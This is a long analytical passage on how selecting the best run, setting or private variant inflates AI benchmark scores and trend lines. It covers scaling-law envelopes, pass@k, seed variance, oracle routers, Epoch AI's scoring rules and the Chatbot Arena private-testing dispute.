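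Bands with equal numbers of models would keep c(n) constant, but they would be very wide where models are scarce. Equal numbers are also hard to achieve in practice, because all descendants of a base model share one compute figure and so must fall in the same band. For one of their comparison methods, Zhang and colleagues move upwards through the compute values, close a band once it holds a target number of models, and merge bands that are too small. A band can still exceed the target if it contains a base model with many descendants, such as Llama 3 8B, which had 197 in the first quarter of 2025 alone.

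They also compared these band-by-band estimates with a smooth curve, measuring how far the share of models below each estimated boundary differed from the intended 98%. On the data used for fitting, the average error was 1.7 percentage points for the bands and 1.8 for the curve. On models from the following period, it was 2.8 for the bands and 2.2 for the curve, which suggests that the bands had partly fit noise in the older data.

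Astronomers face a related problem when they estimate how the number of stars declines with mass. *Numerical biases on IMF determinations created by binning* reports fits to samples from a distribution with a known slope of −2.35. With bands of equal width, the average fitted slope was too shallow in all twenty cases, and was −1.51 in the worst. The error came from giving sparsely filled bands the wrong statistical weights, so unevenly filled bands can bias the slope even when the fit uses every observation instead of only the top values.

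### Why the best training loss is safer

Selecting the best result at each compute level causes much less trouble with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used this method to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. They trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, with four training lengths for each size, and smoothed the loss curve of every run. They then picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. Power laws fitted to the selected points imply that the best model size and the best number of training tokens both grow with the square root of compute.

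Luck has little influence on this envelope because repeated training runs reach almost the same loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0027 across five training runs of a 50-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. With that spread, the lowest of ten losses would be about 0.004 below the mean. If a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 0.1, this gap would be 4% of the improvement, and it would change the envelope's slope only to the extent that the gap varied with compute. Hoffmann's team chose all the training runs itself, so hundreds of extra attempts could not accumulate at any one compute level.

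A second method in the same study supports the result. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets, then fitted a parabola to the final losses for each budget. The fit uses the model with the lowest loss and its neighbours. This method gave an exponent of 0.49 for model size, compared with 0.50 from the envelope.

Loss is noisier when it is high. For one dataset, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) assumes a standard deviation of 0.05 for losses above 7 and 0.002 for losses below 3. Luck therefore affects the points on an envelope more at very small budgets or early in training, where losses are high.

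Systematic errors can also bias the slope of an envelope that has almost no noise. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this happened in a 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, which used losses from partway through training runs whose learning-rate schedules were set for longer runs. Those losses were too high, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

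Benchmark accuracy is far noisier than loss. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of 1B models on ARC Challenge, a science test, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 versions saved during training. The best of these versions would score roughly 0.9 points above their average. Across 30 benchmarks, they also found that scaling predictions tended to be less accurate where scores fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.65.

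*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares 1.3B-parameter models trained with eight random seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the models saw the same data in the same order and only their initial weights differed. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable, but the paper describes it as an unreliable measure of capability on its own. Replacing accuracy with loss therefore gives a steadier trend, but in a quantity that may matter less.

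### More tokens buy more attempts

The horizontal axis can also show the tokens or money spent on answering questions. The number of attempts then often increases along the axis, because a larger budget allows more of them. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A curve that counts the problem as solved whenever any answer is correct will rise steeply, although the model has not changed.

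Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, studied this kind of selection with 21 models and 16 benchmarks, collecting ten answers from each model to each question. Their frontier is the highest accuracy available at each cost if a hypothetical selector with perfect information chose the best model for every question. They correct for two opposing biases. A single model's score understates what the models could do together, because different models solve different questions. But choosing the model with the highest observed success rate on each question overstates their combined ability, because some of those rates are high by chance. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the highest success rate over ten answers would average 79%.

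To remove the luck, Fowler and colleagues track how the estimate falls as the number of answers per model grows, and extrapolate to an unlimited number. They check the result against simulated data and a statistical model of question difficulty and model aptitude. In their simulations, the decline followed a simple power law only with about 50 or more answers per model, so extrapolating from ten is uncertain. The correction lowered the oracle's average accuracy from 89.4% to 88.8%, with the largest drop on the programming test BigCodeBench, from 53.6% to 49.1%. It changed cost much more, raising the oracle's average cost by about half.

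With the correction, the oracle reduced errors by 54% relative to the best single model on each benchmark. This figure is an average of percentage reductions, so it gives a lot of weight to tests that models have almost solved. An improvement from 95.1% to 99.3% on the C++ part of HumanEval-X counts as an 86% reduction, while an improvement from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 counts as 14%. Accuracy averaged over all the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which is a 36% reduction in errors.

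The paper's larger figure, an 82% reduction, allows ten answers from each of the 21 models and counts a question as solved if any of the 210 is correct. This assumes an oracle, a judge that recognises the correct answer without error and at no cost. The abstract describes the comparison as one at matched cost, but the average cost reported in the paper is $9.34, against $0.17 for the best single model. Random guessing alone would produce some of the gain. Each GPQA Diamond question has four possible answers, so at least one of 21 independent random guessers would be right 99.8% of the time. With one answer per model, the oracle scores 100% on this test.

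Fowler and colleagues state that the frontier is not a deployment strategy. A real system needs a router, a program that chooses a model before anyone knows which answer is correct. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks. An oracle, which chooses a model using the correct answers, beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, whereas the best practical router gained only 1.4 to 2.6. After correcting for picking the best of the eleven selection rules in their formal test, Shihab and colleagues could not establish that even that rule beat the best single model.

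Larger comparisons found similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent routers, including a commercial one, did not outperform the best single model. The routers did particularly badly where the oracle's advantage is greatest. On questions that at most three of 20 small models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right only 23% and 25% of the time. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods and found that many reached similar accuracy, far below the oracle's. More training data, larger text encoders and further tuning raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points.

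Part of the oracle's measured advantage may come from chance. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, examined five copies of one model trained with different random seeds. At one reliability threshold, the estimated advantage of choosing the best copy for each problem was 0.113, and chance variation alone reproduced 0.096 of it. A router cannot learn to exploit chance differences, but in a control experiment where the copies had predictable specialities, a router recovered about half of the oracle's advantage.

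Some tasks have a reliable way to check answers. A computer can check a formal proof, for example, so a system can generate many attempts and keep one that passes. The best of many answers is then a fair measure of that system, as long as the horizontal axis includes the tokens used in failed attempts.

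## How should repeated runs and settings of one model be reduced to one score?

How much a model's score varies from run to run depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. At 0, the model always takes the most probable next token. Epoch AI found that the common programs for running GPQA-Diamond use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. The wording of the instructions also differs between these programs. On tasks that require tools, the scaffold matters more than the temperature or the wording.

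Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, also changes the score, but only if the setting reaches the model. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, the service forwarding its requests did not pass the effort setting to one hosting company, so all three effort levels performed the same. Other hosting faults lowered scores far more. The open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, so the latest points on a plot may be too low until someone repeats the test, which would flatten the end of the trend line.

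Evaluators can repair such faults without looking at the score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the temperature and token limits in advance, retries a failed request up to 30 times, and has people review any question that fails every time. Retrying after a server error does not favour correct answers the way retrying after a wrong answer would.

Averaging repeated runs removes only some of the noise in a score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI obtained a mean of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. A single run would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The other 15 runs reduced it only slightly because they repeated the same 198 questions, and much of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test. Luck is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap, since even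 the best of 16 runs would typically exceed the mean by no more than about 6 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings.

### Four summaries of the same answers

Suppose a model answers five questions in each of three runs, and 1 marks a correct answer.

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Success rate | Any run correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
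| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 20% | 47% | 80% | 40% |

Mean accuracy, the average over all 15 answers, is 47%. Pass@k is the share of questions solved in at least one of k attempts, and pass@3 is 80%. Majority voting, which uses the most common answer to each question, scores 40%. The best complete run scores 60%.

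An analyst who used the mean for this model one year and pass@3 the next would record a gain of 33 points even though the model had not changed. Pass@k is never lower than the best run's score, because every question that the best run solved counts as solved. The best run's score is never lower than the mean.

The four measures also respond differently to more runs. The mean becomes more precise but does not tend to rise. Pass@k rises towards the share of questions that the model has any chance of solving. The score of the best complete run rises more slowly, because a high score requires luck on many questions in the same run.

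Voting across runs favors the model's most common answer. If the wrong answers all agree, a question the model gets right two times in three is scored correct 74% of the time with three runs and 88% with eleven. For a question it gets right one time in three, the figures are 26% and 12%. If the wrong answers differ, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes.

Mean accuracy describes what a user can expect from one attempt. A majority vote over k attempts also describes a system someone could use, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it takes k times the compute. Pass@k describes a usable system only where a reliable check can pick out the correct attempt. The score of the best complete run describes only that run, because nobody can know in advance which run will be best.

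### Best models and unreported attempts, 2018 to 2021

Researchers studied this kind of selection in training runs before large language models became common. Training a neural network usually involves random initial weights and a random order of examples, both controlled by a number called the seed. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times, changing only the seed. The middle half of the accuracies spanned 0.98 points for the classifier and 1.20 for the reading model. The median gaps between successive published results on the same two tests were smaller, at 0.86 and 1.15 points, so a new design could appear to beat the previous one because of a lucky seed.

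Papers at the time usually reported the best single model. Researchers trained several, chose the one with the highest score on a validation set (data reserved for such choices), and published its score on a separate test set. More than ten papers had reported results on the reading test. None gave confidence intervals, and most did not state how many models the researchers had trained.

To measure the effect of that missing number, Bajgar and colleagues trained the reading model 197 more times with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure. The expected test accuracy of the selected model was 61.3% with one training run, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty. If the results had been normally distributed, it would have risen to about 64.5%. The real distribution had a long lower tail, so the first few runs mostly helped avoid a bad result and later runs added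 little.

Choosing on one dataset and reporting on another removes much of the luck. If validation and test scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the expected test score of the selected model is

mean + ρ × c(n) × SD,

where c(n) is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws and the mean and SD are those of the test scores. When only the seed varied, the measured correlations were 0.10 for the image classifier and 0.18 for the reading model. At those values, choosing the best of five raises the expected test score by only 0.12 or 0.21 SD, although the winner's validation score exceeds the average by 1.16 SD. With varied hyperparameters the correlation was 0.83, which corresponds to a gain of 0.97 SD. Good hyperparameters therefore carried over to new questions, whereas a seed that did well on the validation set mostly did not.

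Bajgar and colleagues recommended reporting the expected best of a fixed number of runs, no matter how many runs researchers perform. They chose five runs because someone with one graphics processor could train five copies of the reading model overnight.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) extended this figure to a curve of the expected best validation score for each number of training runs or amount of training time. One experiment compared three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. With less than two hours of training, the simplest representation did best. From about six hours to a day, a pretrained language model called ELMo did best with its weights frozen. With ten days, it was better to train ELMo's weights further. Reporting only the winner would have hidden how much the ranking depended on training time.

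Researchers can also read the curve backwards to estimate how much computation a published score required. For one earlier paper that had not reported this figure, the estimate was about 18 days on a graphics processor.

### The expected best of m runs

For model D in the invented data, averaging the highest score over every pair of runs gave the expected best of two. With N runs and sets of m drawn without replacement, a formula saves listing the sets. Sort the scores from lowest, x(1), to highest, x(N). The score x(i) is the highest in a set if the other m − 1 runs all come from the i − 1 lower ones. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a, gives

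expected best of m = Σ x(i) × C(i − 1, m − 1) / C(N, m).

For the scores 50, 55, 60, 62 and 70 with m = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs. The score 50 is never the higher of a pair. The score 55 is the higher once, 60 twice, 62 three times and 70 four times. The result is

(55 + 2 × 60 + 3 × 62 + 4 × 70) / 10 = 64.1.

The same scores give the whole curve.

| Runs drawn, m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
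|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best | 59.4 | 64.1 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 70.0 |

If a competing model has only two runs, its better score should be compared with 64.1. Comparing it with 70 would favour the first model because it had three more runs. Analysts can use the same method to equalise the number of models in different compute bands. The formula cannot estimate the best of more than N runs, because the observed scores give no information about higher ones.

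Pass@k is the same calculation applied to one question at a time, with scores of 0 and 1. If c of N attempts succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k). For the three runs in the table of right and wrong answers, pass@2 is 67%, while the expected best of two complete runs is 60%.

When m equals N, the formula returns the highest observed score, which depends on a single run. In their 2021 follow-up, Dodge and colleagues tested how often this misleads people who compare two methods. They trained a neural network and a simpler text classifier 100 times each, and the network was better over the full set. They then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 results for each method and compared the estimated best scores. The weaker classifier came out ahead more often when they used the highest observed score than when they used two estimators that allow the same run to appear more than once in a set. One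 of these estimators, introduced in the 2019 study, also gives some weight to the lower scores, so it gives 67.2 instead of 70 for the five scores above with m = 5.

### Maxima inside a training run

Researchers can also select the best score from a single training run. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they often test the program at many points during training. Taking the highest of those results is a form of selection, just like taking the best of several runs.

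In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how repeated runs are reduced to one score, using 26 Atari video games with two to three hours of play per game. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times, while most published results used three or five runs. Researchers usually average the scores at the end of training, but some papers reported the highest score during training or across several runs.

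Switching between these protocols changed scores by more than the real differences between algorithms. The algorithm CURL had appeared better than DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, it did far better than CURL's published results. Their experiment strongly supports DER as the better algorithm. The protocol also explained much of a third algorithm's apparent advantage over DER, that of SUNRISE.

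The number of runs had also changed over the years. Five or fewer became common once the field adopted the Atari games, which take a lot of computing time. A trend line through the best of each paper's runs would therefore have shifted down somewhat at that point, even if the algorithms had kept improving at the same pace.

Papers on these games commonly average each game's score over the runs and then take the median over the games, but this median is biased when there are few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the median's expected value differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a competitor. The size and direction of the bias varied between algorithms, so using the same number of runs for each would not have cancelled it.

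### Eighty runs on olympiad mathematics

Repeating an evaluation is much cheaper than repeating a training run. Evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, according to Epoch AI. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 reasoning models 80 times on each of four olympiad-style mathematics contests. Each contest has only 30 questions, so single runs are very noisy. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the best of its 80 runs would be expected to score about 72%.

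Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 models by mean accuracy over all 80 runs and tested how closely rankings from a single run matched that reference. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. On the hardest contest, single-run rankings had an average tau of 0.79, which means about 20 of the 190 model pairs were in the wrong order. Pooling the four contests raised tau to 0.865, or about 13 wrong pairs. Even small ranking errors can change a trend line, because the order of two successive releases determines whether the later one sets a record.

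With all 80 runs, the choice of ranking method mattered less. The paper compares 72 methods, and their average agreement with the reference was between 0.93 and 0.95 on the four contests. Not all of the remaining differences can come from too few runs. On the hardest contest, ranking by pass@2 gave a tau of 0.937, which means about six pairs of models were in a different order, because pass@2 measures something other than mean accuracy. A model that solves many questions occasionally can rank above one that solves fewer questions every time.

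Hariri and colleagues also tried to stabilise the single-run rankings by adding one answer per question at temperature 0. This reduced the variance by 16% to 52% and gave the best agreement of any method on three of the contests. On the pooled questions, however, it lowered tau from 0.865 to 0.786. Some models do relatively better or worse at temperature 0 than at the original setting, so combining runs from several settings can make a ranking more stable but move it away from the ranking it is meant to estimate.

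### The best setting and the luckiest run

A score at a setting chosen in advance describes a system that people can use. A customer who selects high reasoning effort gets it every time and pays for the additional tokens. The score from the luckiest of several runs at that setting is no use to the customer, because the next run will probably score lower.

Suppose a model has four equally good settings, each with a true accuracy of 70%. An evaluator runs each one 16 times, and the scores vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points.

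| Rule for the reported score | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Mean at a setting chosen in advance | 70.0% |
| Highest of the four means | 70.8% |
| Highest of four single runs, one per setting | 73.1% |
| Highest of all 64 runs | 77.0% |

Averaging the runs within each setting before comparing settings removes most of the luck. If one setting is truly 5 points better than the others, it will almost always have the highest of the four means, and choosing it this way adds virtually no bias. The highest-scoring of the 16 runs at that setting would still be about 5 points too high. Choosing the setting on separate questions, as METR does with scaffolds, avoids the bias altogether.

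For the ECI, Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score across settings on each benchmark. Its own tests mostly average several runs at each setting, so luck should have little effect on those scores. Mordi reported for the news site Aigazine that the index used to treat settings as separate entries, which counted models with many settings several times. An earlier Epoch AI table lists GPT-5 mini at medium effort with 141.96 and GPT-5 nano at high effort with 138.81. The merged entries now score 145.9 and 141.1. The new rule may explain part of the increase, but Epoch AI has also added benchmarks and refitted the index since then.

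Because the rule applies to each benchmark separately, a model's final rating can combine results that no single setting achieved. Suppose high effort scores 60% on one test and 50% on another, while low effort scores 55% and 54%. The index would use 60% and 54%. These scores fairly represent the results of a user who knows which setting suits each kind of task, but they overstate the results of a user who never changes the setting.

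Taking the highest-scoring setting can also affect the slope. Models from 2023 had no effort setting, whereas gpt-oss has three levels. If three settings are equally good and each has one run with an SD of 3 points, taking the highest adds 2.5 points to the newer model's expected score and nothing to the older one's. Averaging 16 runs per setting reduces the addition to 0.6 points. Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove it, because a new maximum is taken on each one. But if high effort really improves the answers, the higher score reflects a real gain in capability and should be included in the trend.

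Selection in developers' own reports probably biases the trend in the opposite direction. These reports supply the scores for 14 of the index's 59 benchmarks, mostly older ones such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose evaluations that make their models look better. It limits this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. If early models depend more on the developers' figures, any exaggeration would raise the start of the trend more than the end.

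Epoch AI's test of learning in a board game shows how one chart can mix scores calculated under different rules. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the game ten times, takes notes, and can complete up to 21 objectives per playthrough. Until July 2026, the score was the mean of the last two playthroughs. Epoch AI then switched to the better of the two, to match the scoring of human players in a parallel study. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but it raises a model's score by half the difference between the two playthroughs. If they differ by two objectives, the new rule adds one objective, or 4.8 percentage points. Epoch AI kept the old scores for models it did not retest, and warns that old and new scores are not directly comparable.

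In August, Epoch AI began testing every model at two compaction thresholds and reporting the better result. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary once the text reaches the threshold length. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher at the lower threshold and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, so using one threshold for both would have put one of them at a serious disadvantage. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 0.4 points, less than a tenth of an objective.

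By September, it was clear that only the Claude Fable models benefited from the higher threshold. Epoch AI now sets the threshold in advance, using the higher one for those models and the lower one for all others. It bases this choice on earlier results, so luck in a new model's runs can no longer affect it. But older models keep the better of their two results. A line through the whole chart would be too steep where the scoring changed from the mean to the better playthrough, and slightly too flat where Epoch AI stopped choosing between thresholds.

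## What happens when a developer tests many variants and publishes the best?

Epoch AI publishes its rules for choosing among a model's settings, so readers can account for their effect. But a developer that tests variants privately usually publishes only the best one's score. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a website where people compare chatbots.

### From votes to ratings

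A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simple win rates would favour models that met weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strengths of all the models together:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)),

where β_i is the strength of model i. The published rating is 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β, or about 1000 + 174 × β. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of their battles, and one rated 10 points above should win 51.4%.

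The standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points after n votes in battles between equally strong models, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The error is larger when the models are unevenly matched.

### 27 private variants before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers used the site. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Based on the responses, they attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterward. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding, and Google had 10 on the main leaderboard.

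The count of 27 is approximate, because it relies on the models' own answers and the team could not identify 14 other private models. The 27 may not all have been candidates for the same release. The losing scores are not public, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how much it gained by choosing the best one.

To estimate the possible gain, Singh and colleagues simulated battles for up to 50 variants with an average true rating of 1200 and recorded the highest estimated rating. With 20 variants, that rating was about 50 points higher than without private testing. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten variants, which doesn't match this result.

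They also submitted models to the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical models is little more than ordinary noise. If the reported intervals of roughly ±21 points are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. A gap as large as the one between the two different variants would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

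### The operators' reply

Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its leaderboard. The ratings in the original plot came from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, and the size of the gain depended on the variance, which the researchers had chosen freely. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model. The revised paper does simulate battles and fit that model, but the spread of true ability among the variants remains an assumption.

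The note also estimates that if a developer tests M equally good variants with n votes each, noise raises the highest rating by about C × √(log M / n), where C is a constant. The operators consider this tiny, since n is at least 3,000 and M at most 50. In their simulation, based on real Arena data, 50 identical variants produced a gain of about 11 points. They argue that fresh votes after release reduce this gain towards zero, that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

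Arena pointed out that, in the real submissions, the intervals of the identical copies overlap. It also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Arena also objected that the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out models with open weights, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The revised paper's separate estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6% of the data, which is close to Arena's figure.

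The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. The operators' rules, as Willison (2024) quoted them, already allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena did not promise to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants until it published its reply.

### The formula with numbers

The note does not give a value for C, but combining the standard error with the √(2 ln M) rule for the best of M normal draws gives C = 347.4 × √2, or about 491, with natural logarithms. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the gain is

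491 × √(ln 50 / 3,000) = 17.7 points.

Singh and colleagues get the same figure for identical variants. The √(2 ln M) rule overshoots, so a better estimate is 14.3 points, which uses the exact expected maximum of 50 draws (2.25 SDs). The operators' 11 points would correspond to a C of about 305.

These gains are all small, because a model with a 14-point lead should win only 52% of its battles. They can still change a ranking, since four models scored between the identical copies, which were 17 points apart. With only 1,000 votes per variant, the exact calculation gives a gain of 25 points.

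Fresh votes remove the luck more slowly if the old votes still count. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after, and the rating weights them all equally, the 14.3 points of luck shrink only to 8.6. Reducing them to 1.4 would take 27,000 fresh votes. Discarding the old votes would remove the luck immediately but make the rating noisier at first.

A model also has to keep receiving new votes for a lucky rating to be corrected. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025. Any luck left in those models' ratings would stay there and affect any trend line that includes them.

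### Real differences and the voters' taste

Arena's 11 points and the paper's 50 points measure different things, because Arena's operators simulated identical variants, whereas Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in true ability. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each will score about 47 points above the average. The paper's figure is 56 because it was calculated with the rule that overshoots. Splitting the 47-point lead in proportion to the variances attributes 4 points to luck and 43 to real differences in ability.

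More votes would therefore remove less than a tenth of the gain. Voters really do prefer the winning variant to the developer's typical one, so the 43 points are not an error in the winner's rating, although Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a selection bias. The operators are right that this preference is real, but that means their formula for luck doesn't measure the largest part of the gain. A competitor who could submit only one variant would miss out on that part. Neither side measured the spread among a large developer's private variants, so the size of the real gain in practice remains unknown.

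A variant can also win because it suits the taste of Arena's visitors. Before the dispute, Arena's operators had said that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised to optimise for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fresh votes cannot correct for this and only measure the preference more precisely, because new visitors will tend to like the same things.

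Singh and colleagues tested how far such tuning could go by training three copies of a 7B model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU was slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment does not measure a gain on the real leaderboard. It does show that a model can improve greatly on prompts from one source without improving on a broader test.

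Private testing makes this kind of tuning easier, because Arena shares conversations with the developers of the models it tests. Prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Even without any tuning, choosing variants by Arena rating improves other abilities only to the extent that they correlate with that rating. Suppose the variants' true Arena ratings correlate at 0.3 with their ability in mathematics. Ignoring noise, the best of 50 variants on Arena would be 2.25 SDs above average in Arena rating, but only about 0.7 SDs above average in mathematics.

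### A trend with more variants each year

As an invented example, suppose a developer's typical variant improves by 30 points a year while the number of private variants grows from 1 to 5 to 50. Each variant receives 3,000 votes before release.

| Rating | Year 1: 1 variant | Year 2: 5 variants | Year 3: 50 variants | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical variant, true rating | 1200 | 1230 | 1260 | 30 |
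| Best of identical variants, at launch | 1200 | 1237 | 1274 | 37 |
| Best of identical variants, after many fresh votes | 1200 | 1230 | 1260 | 30 |
| Best of differing variants (SD 20), at launch | 1200 | 1254 | 1307 | 54 |
| Best of differing variants, after many fresh votes | 1200 | 1252 | 1303 | 51 |

If the variants are identical, the best one scores highest only by luck, and an analyst can recover the correct slope by waiting for new votes. Launch-day ratings would still include that luck, so a chart built from old announcements would be steeper than one built from the current leaderboard. The last point on a current chart may also be too high, because the newest model has had the least time to collect votes.

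If the variants differ, the line rises by 51 points a year no matter how many votes are collected. This slope is accurate for the models people can use, but 21 of the 51 points come from testing more variants. A developer who stayed at 50 variants would gain only 30 points a year. Doubling to 100 variants would give a one-time gain of only about 5 points.

Choosing variants that suit the taste of Arena's visitors makes the Arena trend steeper without a matching rise on other tests. If the 21 points came entirely from styles of answer that those visitors like, they would not appear in the trend for mathematics or programming scores. An analyst could check for this by comparing the Arena trend with trends on tests that the developers did not use to choose their variants.

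### Hidden variants on fixed benchmarks

Developers can also test many variants on an ordinary benchmark and publish the best. Those variants all answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated, which limits how much luck can raise the best score. On Arena, variants mostly receive different prompts and voters, so their errors should be closer to independent.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a developer would have to test before luck could plausibly explain a published lead. In its main examples, choosing the best of 27 correlated variants raises the lead needed to make luck implausible as much as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. The range is wide because the correlation is hard to determine. In one family of five tuned models, it was 0.90 for individual answers but 0.46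 for the combined score on two tests. The smaller test had 8.6% of the questions but caused 91% of the noise in the combined score.

Yang and Chen then examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants, only three leads were statistically convincing, and ordinary noise could explain the other 391. One of the three was the top-ranked model's lead. With their simplest correction, it would remain convincing with up to about 13 to 17 hidden variants at the correlations they considered most relevant, but not with 27.

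### Disclosure rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests and limit each developer to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena has adopted neither rule. In its reply, it promised instead that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

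LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 8 September, introduced a broader but less specific rule. Any score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until the released model has enough fresh votes, however many variants the developer tested. The policy does not define "enough", and it allows all developers to test multiple variants. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the "preliminary" label appeared on the leaderboard on 18 September.

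By April 2026, Arena had also added conditions for models that enter the leaderboard shortly before their general release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, make the model public within two weeks, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. These conditions guard against a developer earning a rating with one model and releasing another, but they don't limit how many variants the developer can choose from.

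Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test multiple private variants, as capacity permits. Arena shares the results privately. A developer may withdraw an unreleased model before its test ends, but tests of public models continue until Arena publishes a score. The rules do not require anyone to disclose the number of variants or the losing scores. Arena does now keep a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had also asked for.

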